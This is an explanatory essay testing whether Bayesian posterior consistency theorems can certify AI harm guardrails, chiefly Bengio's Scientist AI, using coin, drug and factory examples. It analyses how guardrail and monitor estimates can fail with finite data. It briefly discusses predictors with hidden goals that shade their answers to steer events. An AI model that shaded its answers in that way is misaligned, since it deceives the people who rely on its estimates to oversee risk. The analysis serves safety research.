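# Whether posterior consistency theorems can certify an AI world model trained on finite data

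## Bayesian world models and what a certificate must state

In Bayesian learning, a learner spreads belief over competing theories and reweights them as observations come in. Posterior consistency theorems give conditions under which, as data accumulate without limit, all of that belief ends up arbitrarily close to the true theory. Some AI safety researchers hope to base trust in powerful AI on such results. They would train a system to approximate Bayesian beliefs about the world, then use its estimates of harm to decide which actions to allow. However, the theorems describe what happens with unlimited data, and any real system learns from a finite dataset.

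### Two theories of a coin

Someone draws a coin from one of two boxes. Coins in the first box are fair, and coins in the second land heads 75% of the time. A theory is a probability distribution over possible observations. Here the fair theory gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the biased theory gives it 0.75. These two theories form the model class, the set of theories to which the learner gives any weight. The learner has no reason to prefer either box before the first toss, so its prior, the weights it starts with, is 0.5 for each theory.

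Each theory assigns a probability to any given run of tosses, and statisticians call that probability the likelihood of the run under the theory. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior. With only two theories it is easier to follow the odds. A head is 1.5 times as probable under the biased theory as under the fair one (0.75 against 0.5), so every head multiplies the odds on bias by 1.5. A tail is half as probable (0.25 against 0.5), so every tail halves them. Here is one run of ten tosses:

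| Toss | Result | Odds on bias | Posterior weight of the biased theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tossing | – | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Heads | 1.50 | 0.600 |
| 2 | Heads | 2.25 | 0.692 |
| 3 | Tails | 1.13 | 0.529 |
| 4 | Heads | 1.69 | 0.628 |
| 5 | Heads | 2.53 | 0.717 |
| 6 | Heads | 3.80 | 0.792 |
| 7 | Tails | 1.90 | 0.655 |
| 8 | Heads | 2.85 | 0.740 |
| 9 | Heads | 4.27 | 0.810 |
| 10 | Heads | 6.41 | 0.865 |

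The table and its set-up contain two kinds of probability, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes with a biased-coin example of its own. The 0.75 is an objective chance, a fact about the coin. The 0.865 is a degree of belief, which depends on the learner's initial beliefs. After the same ten tosses, a learner who began at 99 to 1 against bias would give the biased theory a weight of only 0.06.

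To predict the next toss, the learner averages the two theories' predictions, weighting each by its posterior. This average, called the posterior prediction, gives tails a probability of 0.865 × 0.25 + 0.135 × 0.5, or 0.284. Suppose a machine will toss the coin once more and tails will injure someone. The probability of harm is then 0.25 under one theory and 0.5 under the other, and the learner's estimate is 0.284. A guardrail is a rule that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the guardrail would have blocked the machine after the seventh toss, when the estimate was 0.336, but it allows the machine after the tenth. If the coin is in fact fair, the guardrail has allowed an action with a true risk of 0.5.

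### Why the models of interest are flexible

Two theories were enough because the coin came from known boxes. Nobody has a complete list of possible theories for the world, so the proposals at issue use flexible models, which can fit almost any pattern. Large neural networks are flexible, and so is the class of all computer programs. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests using this class with a prior that favours short programs. A program L bits long gets a prior weight proportional to 2 to the power −L.

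For the coin, one program might predict heads with probability three quarters on every toss. Another might do the same for ten tosses and then predict tails for ever. Both give the ten tosses in the table the same likelihood, so their relative weights still depend only on that prior. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the first program's weight both before and after those tosses.

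People want a class this large for judging harm because a small one may omit the mechanism by which an action does damage. Averaging over the class is attractive for a separate reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which two explanations fit the data equally well, but an action is harmful under only one of them. A network that assigns all its probability to the harmless explanation scores just as well on ordinary training objectives. A posterior prediction gives weight to both explanations, so the estimated risk stays well above zero. The paper applies the same reasoning to ambiguous safety instructions.

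Bayes' rule is easy to apply to two theories by hand, but nobody can enumerate all programs and reweight each one. We therefore distinguish two posteriors. The exact posterior, P_n, is what Bayes' rule yields from the prior and n observations with no computational error. The computed posterior, Q, is what a trained system outputs as its approximation. A world model may be an explicit weighted set of theories or a network that answers questions as if it contained one.

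Scientist AI is a prominent proposal of this kind, developed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others at the research organisation LawZero. Its core is a non-agentic predictor, a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs a probability of 0.05. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises. They also use the predictor as a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too far above the risk from releasing nothing. Their accuracy claims are asymptotic in both data and computation.

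### How fast evidence builds up

How quickly should a learner expect to tell two theories apart? Logarithms make this easy to answer, because they turn the multiplication of odds into addition. If the coin is biased, a head adds 0.405 to the natural logarithm of the odds on bias and a tail takes away 0.693. Heads come up three quarters of the time, so the average gain per toss is

0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131.

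This number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the biased theory from the fair one. For a true theory τ* and a rival τ, the KL divergence is the expected value of ln(τ*(x)/τ(x)) when the observation x comes from τ*. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. *Beyond the Kullback--Leibler divergence* (2026) relates it to belief: the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio, whose expected value is the KL divergence. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence changes when the theories are swapped: when the fair theory is the true one, the average gain in its favour is 0.144 nats per toss.

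Ten tosses of the biased coin should thus yield about 1.31 nats, or odds of 3.7 to 1. The run in the table reached 6.4 to 1, a little higher than expected. The average log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 after about 35 tosses.

That figure depends heavily on how much the theories differ. If the boxes held coins that land heads 50% and 51% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.0002 nats per toss, and reaching the same odds would take about 23,000 tosses.

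### Two forms of guarantee

Under an asymptotic guarantee, for every tolerance, however small, there is some N such that the error stays below the tolerance at every sample size beyond N. For example, the error could be the probability that the posterior gives more weight to the wrong theory. For the coin with heads at 75%, that probability is 22% after ten tosses (it happens whenever six or fewer are heads), about 3% after fifty and under 1% after a hundred. The asymptotic guarantee establishes only that this sequence goes to zero.

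For the 51% coin against the fair one, the same error is still about 46% after a hundred tosses, but it also goes to zero in the limit, so the asymptotic statement is true of both coins. Replacing the first million entries of either sequence with 50% would not change this, because no finite part of a sequence affects its limit. Someone who has a hundred tosses and knows only that N exists therefore cannot tell whether a hundred is enough.

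A finite-sample guarantee instead limits the error at a given n to at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail on the coin has such a guarantee. If the coin is fair, allowing the toss is an error, and after ten tosses the guardrail makes this error only if at least eight were heads. (Seven heads leave the estimated harm at 0.330, above the threshold of 0.3.) Of the 1,024 equally likely runs of a fair coin, 56 have at least eight heads. If the coin is biased, the true risk is 0.25 and allowing the toss is not an error. So at n = 10, with probability at least 94.5%, the guardrail will not allow a toss whose true probability of harm is above 0.3, which makes ε 0.3 and δ about 0.055. The guarantee covers only safety. When the coin is biased and the toss acceptable, the guardrail still blocks it about 47% of the time.

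Counting runs is rarely possible outside toy problems, so statisticians use inequalities instead. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a standard one. The probability that a coin with bias p shows exactly k heads in n tosses is at most e^(−n × kl(k/n‖p)), where kl is the KL divergence between a coin with bias k/n and one with bias p. For eight heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, this bound is 14.6%, about three times the true probability of 4.4%. But the bound holds for every n, without any appeal to a limit.

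*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves one bound on harm that holds once the sample size reaches some unspecified N, and another that holds at every sample size at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What a certificate must name

A certificate is a finite-sample guarantee about a named system, with premises that people can either check or openly assume. The coin's guarantee qualifies, and it shows what any certificate has to name:

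- The system. The 5.5% belongs to a guardrail that computes the exact posterior and blocks above 0.3. With a trained network, the system is that network, with its particular weights and its particular guardrail. A theorem about P_n covers it only if something also bounds the gap between Q and P_n.

- The quantity bounded. For the coin, this is the true probability of harm from the next toss. Average accuracy over many questions is a different quantity, and a predictor can do well on it while going badly wrong on the few questions where someone could get hurt.

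- The sample size, which for the coin is ten tosses.

- The error probability, along with the procedure it applies to. The 5.5% assumes one decision, taken after the tenth toss. Suppose the operator instead consults the guardrail after every toss and runs the machine at the first approval. Four heads in a row are then enough, and the probability that a fair coin wins approval at some point in the ten tosses is 12.9%.

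- The premises. The coin came from one of the two boxes, the tosses are independent, and the arithmetic is right. Suppose a third box held coins with heads at 65%. The true risk would be 0.35, which is over the threshold, yet the guardrail would allow such a coin 26% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to check. The number of boxes may have to stand as an assumption, in which case the certificate should state it as one.

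## The argument from convergence to trust

Ideally, a guardrail would compare its threshold with the true probability of harm. Nobody knows that number, so a Bayesian system supplies an estimate instead. The case for accepting the estimate is that the system's answers are close to the exact posterior, and the exact posterior is close to the truth. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

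1. A consistency theorem covers this model class. As n grows without limit, the exact posterior P_n puts all its mass arbitrarily near the true theory τ*.
2. The dataset is large enough. At the n actually available, P_n is already as near to the truth as decisions about harm require.
3. The class contains the truth. The true theory is one of those to which the prior gives positive weight.
4. The computed posterior is close to the exact one. On the questions that the guardrail asks, Q and P_n give nearly the same answers.
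5. Deployment resembles the data. The theory that produced the observations also governs the cases in which the system will judge harm.

Therefore, when judging harm, people may treat the system's probabilities as the truth.

This reasoning is valid, up to small errors. Let r be the true probability of harm from some action, r_n the probability under P_n, and q the probability that the system outputs. Then

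|q − r| ≤ |q − r_n| + |r_n − r|.

Premise 4 keeps q close to r_n, and the other four premises together keep r_n close to r.

The coin from the two boxes satisfies every premise except the one about dataset size. Consistency holds for two distinct coins, the true coin is in the class, the arithmetic is exact, and the next toss uses the same coin. But after eight heads in ten tosses, the estimated harm of 0.284 is off by 0.034 if the coin is biased and by 0.216 if it is fair, entirely because there were only ten tosses.

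The argument appeals partly because it seems to get stronger as AI does. When Bengio and colleagues announced their 2024 bounds on harm, Bengio noted that an estimator can converge on the exact posterior with unlimited computation, even if data is limited. Most catastrophe scenarios get worse as AI becomes more powerful, but here extra computing power could tighten the safety bounds. However, extra computation only brings q closer to r_n and does not change the distance between r_n and r.

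This five-premise argument is a reconstruction. The Scientist AI papers supply most of the premises but do not assert the full argument. Premise 1 draws on the consistency result that Bengio and colleagues use as the starting point for their 2024 harm bounds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, their 2026 paper, covers the other premises most fully.

### What the 2026 paper requires

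The theories in the 2026 paper are causal models, which are programs that compute each variable from its causes and some independent noise. A causal model is correct if assuming it makes the prior agree with the true distribution about everything. In the paper's second version, Requirement 3.11 states that the class contains at least one correct model. Since the prior gives every model positive weight, this requirement amounts to premise 3. The paper justifies it by how much the class can express. The models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, so the class should include every known scientific model by the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

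Requirement 3.16 is that, as n grows, the dataset comes to reveal as much about which causal model is correct as all the potentially observable facts would. The measure used is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely boxes, the initial uncertainty is 0.693 nats. One toss removes 0.034 nats on average, ten tosses remove about 0.26, and the total approaches 0.693 as the number of tosses grows. A dataset that recorded the first toss over and over would fail the requirement because its total would stay at 0.034.

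Requirement 3.16 differs from premise 2 because it describes only the limit. Mutual information is also an average over possible worlds, weighted by their prior probability, and the actual world may have very little weight. If the true theory has prior weight w, the information still missing in the actual world can be up to 1/w times the average. For a 100-bit program with prior weight 2^(−100), that factor is more than 10^30. This makes no difference in the limit, where the average missing information is zero, but it could matter a great deal at any particular n.

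Requirement 3.32 is that for every future variable, some past variable has an identical causal mechanism, meaning the rule that turns causes and noise into an effect. The paper describes this as the assumption that causal laws do not change over time. It covers part of premise 5, but a mechanism can stay the same while its inputs move outside the range of the data. For example, the steel in a bridge obeys the same laws under ten tonnes as under a hundred, yet records of light traffic are poor evidence about the load at which the bridge breaks. Averaging over many theories does not help if they all extrapolate from light traffic in the same way. At least one theory with appreciable weight must predict the break.

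The paper acknowledges this kind of failure, warning that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. It compares this to well-established scientific theories that new experiments overturn in previously untested conditions.

### From the requirements to accuracy

Proposition 4.16 is the paper's main formal result about accuracy. It treats the predictor as a confidence classifier, which answers True when its probability is close to 1, False when it is close to 0, and Unknown otherwise. The proof goes as follows:

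- P_n is the only predictor with zero loss, so with enough computation Q approaches P_n on each query. (This presupposes that training actually reaches the minimum, which the authors assume.)

- As n grows, P_n approaches P_∞, the posterior given the whole unlimited dataset. This happens with probability 1, provided that the data are informative about the query.

- The error rate of Q as a classifier therefore approaches the error rate of P_∞.

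The authors add that the error rate may go up as well as down along the way.

The result is about P_∞, which need not match the truth on every question. In an earlier blog post, Bengio explained that several causal models can remain compatible with even infinite data if nobody has intervened to tell them apart. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. If nothing in the records separates these explanations, P_∞ gives weight to both, and the harm from prescribing the drug more widely remains uncertain. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it means that the argument's conclusion doesn't hold for some questions about harm, even with unlimited data.

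The proposition also covers only statements whose truth can be deduced from the observed data. According to the paper, most statements can't be, and whether an action will hurt someone usually can't be either. Claim 4.18 deals with harm indirectly. The statement "P_n gives this harm a probability below 0.3", for example, is a mathematical statement about the prior and the data, so it is either true or false, however uncertain the harm may be. With enough computation, Q can get it right. For the coin after eight heads in ten tosses, the statement is true because P_n puts the harm at 0.284. It is still true if the coin is fair and the real risk is 0.5.

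Claim 4.19 combines these pieces to conclude that the predictor Q is accurate, given enough data and computation. By the paper's definition, an accurate predictor approaches P_n, interprets queries as people intend them, and is epistemically cautious. Caution means that cases where Q is confident and P_n is not become vanishingly rare, such as when Q puts the probability of a harm below 5% and P_n puts it above 10%. A predictor that repeats P_n's answer is cautious by this definition even when P_n is confident and wrong.

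The paper uses "Theorem" and "Proposition" only for results that follow deductively from its definitions and requirements, and "Claim" for conclusions that also rest on informal reasoning. Claim 4.19 is in the second group because it assumes, among other things, that the system will understand natural language well enough. The paper cites the abilities of existing language models in support of this assumption and recommends testing it in any implementation. In the introduction released on 2 July 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe their accuracy and safety arguments as "semi-formal".

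The paper also explicitly excludes finite-sample and finite-computing-power corrections to the asymptotic accuracy claims, so it leaves premise 2 open.

### The posterior as the standard of judgement

How does accuracy lead to safety? The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at any step. Appendix A offers a simpler fallback for readers who doubt the extra condition behind that theorem. It holds the dataset fixed and lets the amount of training, t, grow without limit. For a harmful event H, the paper defines a quantity a_H(Q). This is the increase in the log-odds of H when the system answers queries through its guardrail, compared with a system that never answers. (If the change is a decrease, a_H is zero.) Designers choose a maximum acceptable increase, A_safe. The result is then

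a_H(Q_t) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe as t → ∞.

The arrow comes from accuracy because, as Q approaches P_n, a guardrail running on Q should come to behave like one running on P_n. The inequality is an assumption called guardrail adequacy.

The log-odds in a_H are the ones that P_n assigns, not the true ones. Suppose a user asks how to dispose of two industrial wastes, and the system's answer is to mix them. Nothing in the training data reveals that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. P_n puts the added probability of a fatal accident at one in 100,000, but the true figure is one in ten. A guardrail that uses P_n therefore releases the answer. The added risk of the deployment, when assessed with P_n, is also almost zero, so the system counts as safe. The training objective would penalise a predictor that gave the true figure, because that predictor would be further from P_n.

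P_n is a suitable standard for the paper's question, which is whether training could produce a system with hidden goals that shades its answers to steer events. Detecting shading requires knowing what an honest answer would have been. P_n works as that honest answer because it depends only on the prior, the data and the query, not on what the answer would cause. The authors accept that P_n may be mistaken when the data are insufficient or the model class is wrong, but they need its mistakes not to be strategic. The argument from convergence to trust instead requires r_n to be close to r, and a predictor can be perfectly honest in the paper's sense while r_n is far from r.

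Despite its name, guardrail adequacy does not fill this gap, because its formal definition also uses P_n's own probabilities. In the example of the two wastes, P_n's estimate of the risk is close to zero, so the condition holds easily. To show that the guardrail protects people from the gas, one must also assume that P_n's estimates of harm are roughly right. The paper treats the accuracy of those estimates as a separate question that its theorems do not settle.

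Adequacy does rule out a different problem, the accumulation of many small risks. Say the guardrail allows each answer to raise the log-odds of a disaster by up to 0.01, and the system gives 1,000 answers. If the increases add, the log-odds can rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A disaster that started at one in a million would then have a probability of about 2%, even though every answer stayed within the limit. Bengio and colleagues therefore state that someone must check or assume adequacy for each harmful event and each deployment, and they leave methods such as a running risk budget to future work.

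### What sets the size of the margin

Exact Bayesian inference is intractable, and real data are finite, shifting and sometimes chosen by an adversary. In Appendix C.2, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that these problems undermine trust in a system that only approximates the posterior. They argue that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory and that accuracy improves with the available resources. In the meantime, they say, the guardrail should keep a conservative margin below its threshold and abstain when uncertainty is large.

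Learning theory also has many bounds that hold at a fixed n, such as the KL inequality for coin tosses, so the first part of the reply does not explain why this guarantee has to be asymptotic. The margin is the more practical suggestion, but how wide should it be?

In Claim 4.18 the margin depends on δ, a bound on the gap between Q and P_n. If δ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.3, the guardrail should allow an action only when Q puts the harm below 0.28. This protects against errors of computation. For the coin there are no such errors, so δ is zero and the margin would be zero as well, yet the guardrail still allows a fair coin 5.5% of the time. A wider margin would reduce that figure, at a price:

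| Margin | Heads needed in ten tosses | Chance of allowing a fair coin (true risk 0.5) | Chance of blocking a biased coin (true risk 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.5% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 9 | 1.1% | 76% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.05 | Never allowed | 0% | 100% |

To choose a row, an operator has to know how often ten tosses produce a misleading posterior, and how far off it is. The percentages in the table come from counting runs of tosses, which is a finite-sample calculation that neither δ nor a theorem about the limit can replace.

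P_n does allow for limited data, since any dangerous theory that keeps appreciable weight raises the estimate of harm, but its calibration depends on the prior. If someone had picked the box by flipping a fair coin, then across many repetitions, the next toss would be tails in 28.4% of the cases with eight heads out of ten. The estimate would be exactly right on average, with no margin needed for calibration, because the prior matches the way the box was picked. We know of no random process that picked our world from the set of all programs with probability 2^(−L), so we have no such match to rely on for a prior of that form.

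Even δ is hard to obtain. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational error to future work, and they list an explicit estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimates as a further engineering direction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio described a system that would put confidence intervals around its own probabilities and reject questions when the intervals were too wide. Bengio has a method for training this part of the system but offers no hard guarantee for it, and says that the formal safety results do not depend on it. That may be true of those results, which concern hidden goals, but a margin that protects against mistaken estimates does depend on the intervals. If they are too narrow in unfamiliar cases, the margin will be too small there.

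Abstaining can also cause harm. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, which is plausible when someone asks for help with a risky experiment, but less so when a doctor needs to know whether two drugs are safe together and the patient is getting worse. The paper notes that such settings need a separate analysis.

### Two readings of the theorems

The theorems have a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, they show that the exact posterior is a sensible target for training. This matters because some targets are bad even in the limit of infinite data. A system that perfectly imitates human text will repeat a popular falsehood however much text it sees, whereas a posterior over explanations of that text can come to favor the explanation that people repeat the claim although it is false. On the strong reading, the theorems justify trusting a particular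 system's probabilities, which requires all five premises to hold for that system's actual n and Q.

On accuracy, the 2026 paper supports the weak reading, as do a co-author's comments on the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues. The co-author described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety, and agreed with the likely objection that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle that the 2024 results assume.

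LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the 2026 paper, mostly agrees. It describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and it excludes "one-off honest mistakes", which would include mixing the two wastes. Yet Iulian Serban, a research director at LawZero, calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems there, and says that it will evaluate possible harm more accurately. That is a prediction about how good its estimates will be, and the theorem does not establish whether they are better than a rival monitor's.

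Bengio's informal statements come closer to the strong reading. In the earlier blog post, Bengio proposed that the AI reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm from it, and wrote that it "can safely execute" the action otherwise. This requires the correct theory to be among the plausible ones, which Bengio took to be true by definition because the correct theory is the best possible account of the data. With finite data, however, a false theory may fit better. If a fair coin lands heads eight times in ten, the biased theory fits the tosses 6.4 times better, leaving the true theory with a weight of 0.135. A learner that counted only theories with a weight above 0.2 as plausible would discard the true theory. Bengio did qualify the claim, noting that confidence depends on the threshold and on the quality of the approximation, and calling a high-probability theory that the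 network misses "the really serious danger".

The research organisation FAR.AI puts the point more boldly in its summary of a later talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. It says that "we can trust it" when such a system expresses high confidence, because it may withhold knowledge but will not lie. (ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it internally believes.) Even if the system will not lie, it does not follow that we can trust its confident answers. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the predictor to a climate model, which gives honest answers because it is indifferent to how people use them. But this indifference does not prevent a climate model from making wrong forecasts when it omits an important feedback.

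The clearest limits on the strong reading come from the same interview, where Bengio expects the first prototypes to be "scrappy" systems that probably won't meet the theorems' conditions but will probably be fine as guardrails. The guarantees require training a model from scratch, which is expensive, and fine-tuning an existing model would lose them. For fine-tuned models, Bengio hopes to show experimentally that more of the new training improves measured honesty without reducing capability.

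## What consistency theorems prove, and for which truths

Consistency theorems differ in their conditions, their definition of "near the truth" and the set of truths they cover. The classic ones assume that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes independently from the same true theory, like repeated tosses of one coin.

### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the first very general consistency theorem in 1949. It assumes that the true theory is drawn at random from the learner's prior and then generates the observations. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) states that the posterior will then, with probability 1, concentrate in every neighbourhood of the true theory. Beyond this, the theorem requires only that different theories be different distributions, plus a technical condition that keeps the probabilities well defined.

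The proof first shows that the posterior weight of any set of theories, B, settles at a limit, and then that this limit is correct. The weight is the learner's current expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the truth is in B and 0 if it isn't. New observations can raise or lower the weight, but the learner expects no change on average, because the current weight already reflects any change it could expect. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must settle at a limit. An infinite run of observations reveals the exact frequency of every event, and any two different theories imply different frequencies for some event, so the infinite run identifies the truth. The weight of B therefore goes to 1 if the truth is in B and to 0 if it isn't.

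In reality the truth is fixed, not drawn at random from the prior. Doob's theorem says that the posterior is consistent for every truth outside some exceptional set to which the prior gives probability zero. Which truths count as exceptional therefore depends on the prior. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) gives the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on one theory. The theorem still applies, but the posterior never moves and is wrong for every other truth. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior can make the guarantee cover a very large set, but accepts that the theorem cannot establish whether consistency holds at any given point. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes that the theorem also doesn't show how large the exceptional set is.

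Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives a small example of an exceptional truth. A parameter θ lies between 1 and 2. If θ is exactly 1, observations are uniform between 0 and 1. For any other θ, they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. The learner's prior is uniform over θ, so it gives the value 1 zero probability. If the true value is nevertheless 1, every observation falls below 1, and among the other values of θ, those close to 2 fit best. The posterior mean of θ is 1.83 after ten observations and 1.98 after a hundred. If the prior had given the value 1 any positive probability, the posterior would have converged to 1.

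### Why a countable class has no exceptions

That remedy works in general for countable classes, whose members one can put in a numbered list. Let P(τ) be the prior weight of theory τ, and F(τ) the probability that the posterior fails to converge to τ when τ is true. According to Doob's theorem, the lottery as a whole has no chance of failure:

Σ P(τ) F(τ) = 0.

None of the terms is negative, so each must be zero. F(τ) is therefore zero wherever P(τ) is positive, and the guarantee is the same for a theory with weight 2^(−1000) as for one with weight 1/2.

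This is how Bengio and colleagues prove Proposition 3.1 of their 2024 paper. They assume a countable class of distinct theories, i.i.d. observations and a positive prior weight for τ*. Then, with probability 1, the posterior weight of τ* itself goes to 1, and τ* is the most probable theory from some sample size N onwards.

The asymptotic bound on harm comes from choosing the theory that maximises posterior weight multiplied by predicted probability of harm. That product is at least as large for the chosen theory as for τ*. Once τ* has the largest weight, the chosen theory has no more weight than τ*, so it must predict at least as high a probability of harm.

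In an uncountable class the sum becomes an integral, and an integral can be zero even if F equals 1 at individual points. Suppose a coin's bias could be any number from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. Each exact bias has a prior probability of zero, so Doob's theorem alone does not guarantee that the learner will recognise a coin with a bias of exactly 0.75, although another argument does guarantee it for coins. Bengio and colleagues state that their proof fails for uncountable classes.

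A world model can easily meet the countability condition, which the draft forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* lists among the conditions that limit the 2024 bounds. All computer programs form a countable class, as do all causal models that someone could write down in text and code. It is harder to ensure that the class contains τ*. Programs can compute only countably many biases, so a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is almost certain not to be among them, although programs can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Proposition 3.1 does not apply if the prior puts weight near the truth but none on it.

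The i.i.d. condition is a more serious limitation, and Bengio and colleagues call it unrealistic. Their appendix gives an example of how consistency can fail without it. Two theories disagree only about the first observation. The true theory gives a 1 with probability 0.1, and its rival gives a 1 with certainty. Both treat every later observation as a fair coin toss. If the prior weights are equal and the first observation is a 1, the true theory's weight drops to 0.09 and stays there. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) studies observations that are independent but not identically distributed. It gives a case where the analogue of Doob's theorem fails, and shows that in one example an assumption about the fixed measurement points is enough for it to hold.

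### When weight near the truth is not enough

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman studied priors that give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. With such a prior, the posterior is consistent if observations can take only finitely many values, but it may be inconsistent if they can take infinitely many. In the infinite case, for any false distribution, some prior meets the condition and yet the posterior converges to that distribution.

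For a simplified version, suppose a factory grades each incident by severity (1, 2, 3 and so on without limit), and the true probability of severity k is 2^(−k).

1. For each number m, let theory τ_m agree with the truth below m but hold that nothing worse than m ever happens. It gives the leftover probability to m itself. For large m this theory is very accurate, since it differs from the truth by at most 2^(−m) on the probability of any event.

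2. Add one rival, ρ, which gives severity k a probability of 3/4 × (1/4)^(k−1). It puts the chance of an incident worse than 5 at about 1 in 1,000, when the true chance is 1 in 32.

3. Give ρ half the prior weight. Spread the other half over the theories τ_m in proportion to e^(−4^m), which falls extremely fast. Every neighbourhood of the truth still has positive weight, because it contains all the τ_m from some m onwards.

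4. Now collect data. One incident worse than m refutes τ_m for good. After 1,000 incidents the worst is typically about 10 or 11, so only theories from there upwards survive. They outpredict ρ by an average of 0.288 nats per incident, or 288 nats in total. But the prior put τ_10 more than a million nats behind.

The learner becomes more confident in the rival ρ as data accumulates, because the evidence against ρ grows in proportion to n, while the prior penalty on the surviving theories grows roughly as n². A guardrail that relied on this posterior would underestimate the risk of an incident worse than 5 by a factor of about 32.

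As Freedman explains, the data at any stage cover only finitely many values, yet the learner has to draw conclusions about all possible values. For those it hasn't observed, it relies on the prior's assumptions about the tail. If the weights were instead proportional to 2^(−m), τ_10 would start only about 7 nats behind and the posterior would converge to the truth. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) makes the same point about Freedman's original example, where more prior mass in the tail restores consistency.

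Proposition 3.1 does not contradict this, because the truth had no prior weight. Suppose we now give the truth a prior weight of 2^(−1000). Its posterior weight will overtake that of ρ, but only after the data favor the truth by about 693 nats, which takes about 2,400 incidents. Until then, the learner relies on ρ just as it did under the inconsistent prior.

### Schwartz's two conditions

Schwartz found conditions that guarantee consistency at a particular truth, even in an uncountable class. One is that, for every ε > 0, the prior must give positive total weight to the theories whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε. The factory example fails this condition because no theory has a divergence smaller than the rival's, which is 0.288. Every τ_m has infinite divergence, however accurate it is otherwise, because it gives zero probability to incidents that do occur.

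The other condition is that, for a neighbourhood V of the truth, there is a test that uses n observations to distinguish the truth from all the theories outside V, with error probabilities that go to zero as n grows. The test must work uniformly, meaning that one sample size must be enough for all of those theories at once. For example, to distinguish a fair coin from coins whose probability of heads differs from 0.5 by at least 0.1, it is enough to check whether the share of heads is within 0.05 of 0.5.

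Let R_n(τ) be the likelihood of the data under τ divided by their likelihood under τ*. Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight outside V as

P_n(outside V) = ∫_(outside V) R_n(τ) dP(τ) / ∫ R_n(τ) dP(τ),

where P is the prior. The proof compares how fast the two integrals can shrink.

- **Numerator.** Once a test on some fixed number of observations has small error rates, one can split the data into blocks of that size, run the test on each and average the verdicts. The error of this combined test falls exponentially. The theories outside V, taken together, therefore cannot keep up with the truth, and the numerator is eventually below e^(−rn) for some r > 0.

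- **Denominator.** Theories with a KL divergence below ε fall behind the truth by less than ε nats per observation in the long run. Since they have positive prior weight, the denominator is eventually above e^(−2εn).

Choosing ε smaller than r/2 makes the ratio go to zero. The size of the prior weight near the truth does not affect this limit, but it does affect how much data is needed before the ratio becomes small.

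These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the gentler weights 2^(−m), the factory's posterior is consistent even though the KL condition still fails. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2013) proves consistency in a model where no prior can satisfy the KL condition. So a posterior may still converge when its prior fails Schwartz's conditions, but showing this requires a different proof.

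### Why the notion of closeness matters

For weak neighbourhoods, suitable tests always exist, so the KL condition alone is enough. Two distributions are weakly close if they give nearly the same average for any bounded quantity that varies continuously with the observation. This is too loose for many decisions. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Divide the range into 1,000 equal slices, and consider a theory with double the true density on the even slices and zero density on the odd ones. This theory is weakly close to the truth, but if harm occurs on the odd slices, it assigns harm a probability of zero when the true probability is a half.

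Barron and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx ).

If this distance is at most d, the two distributions differ by at most d on the probability of every event.

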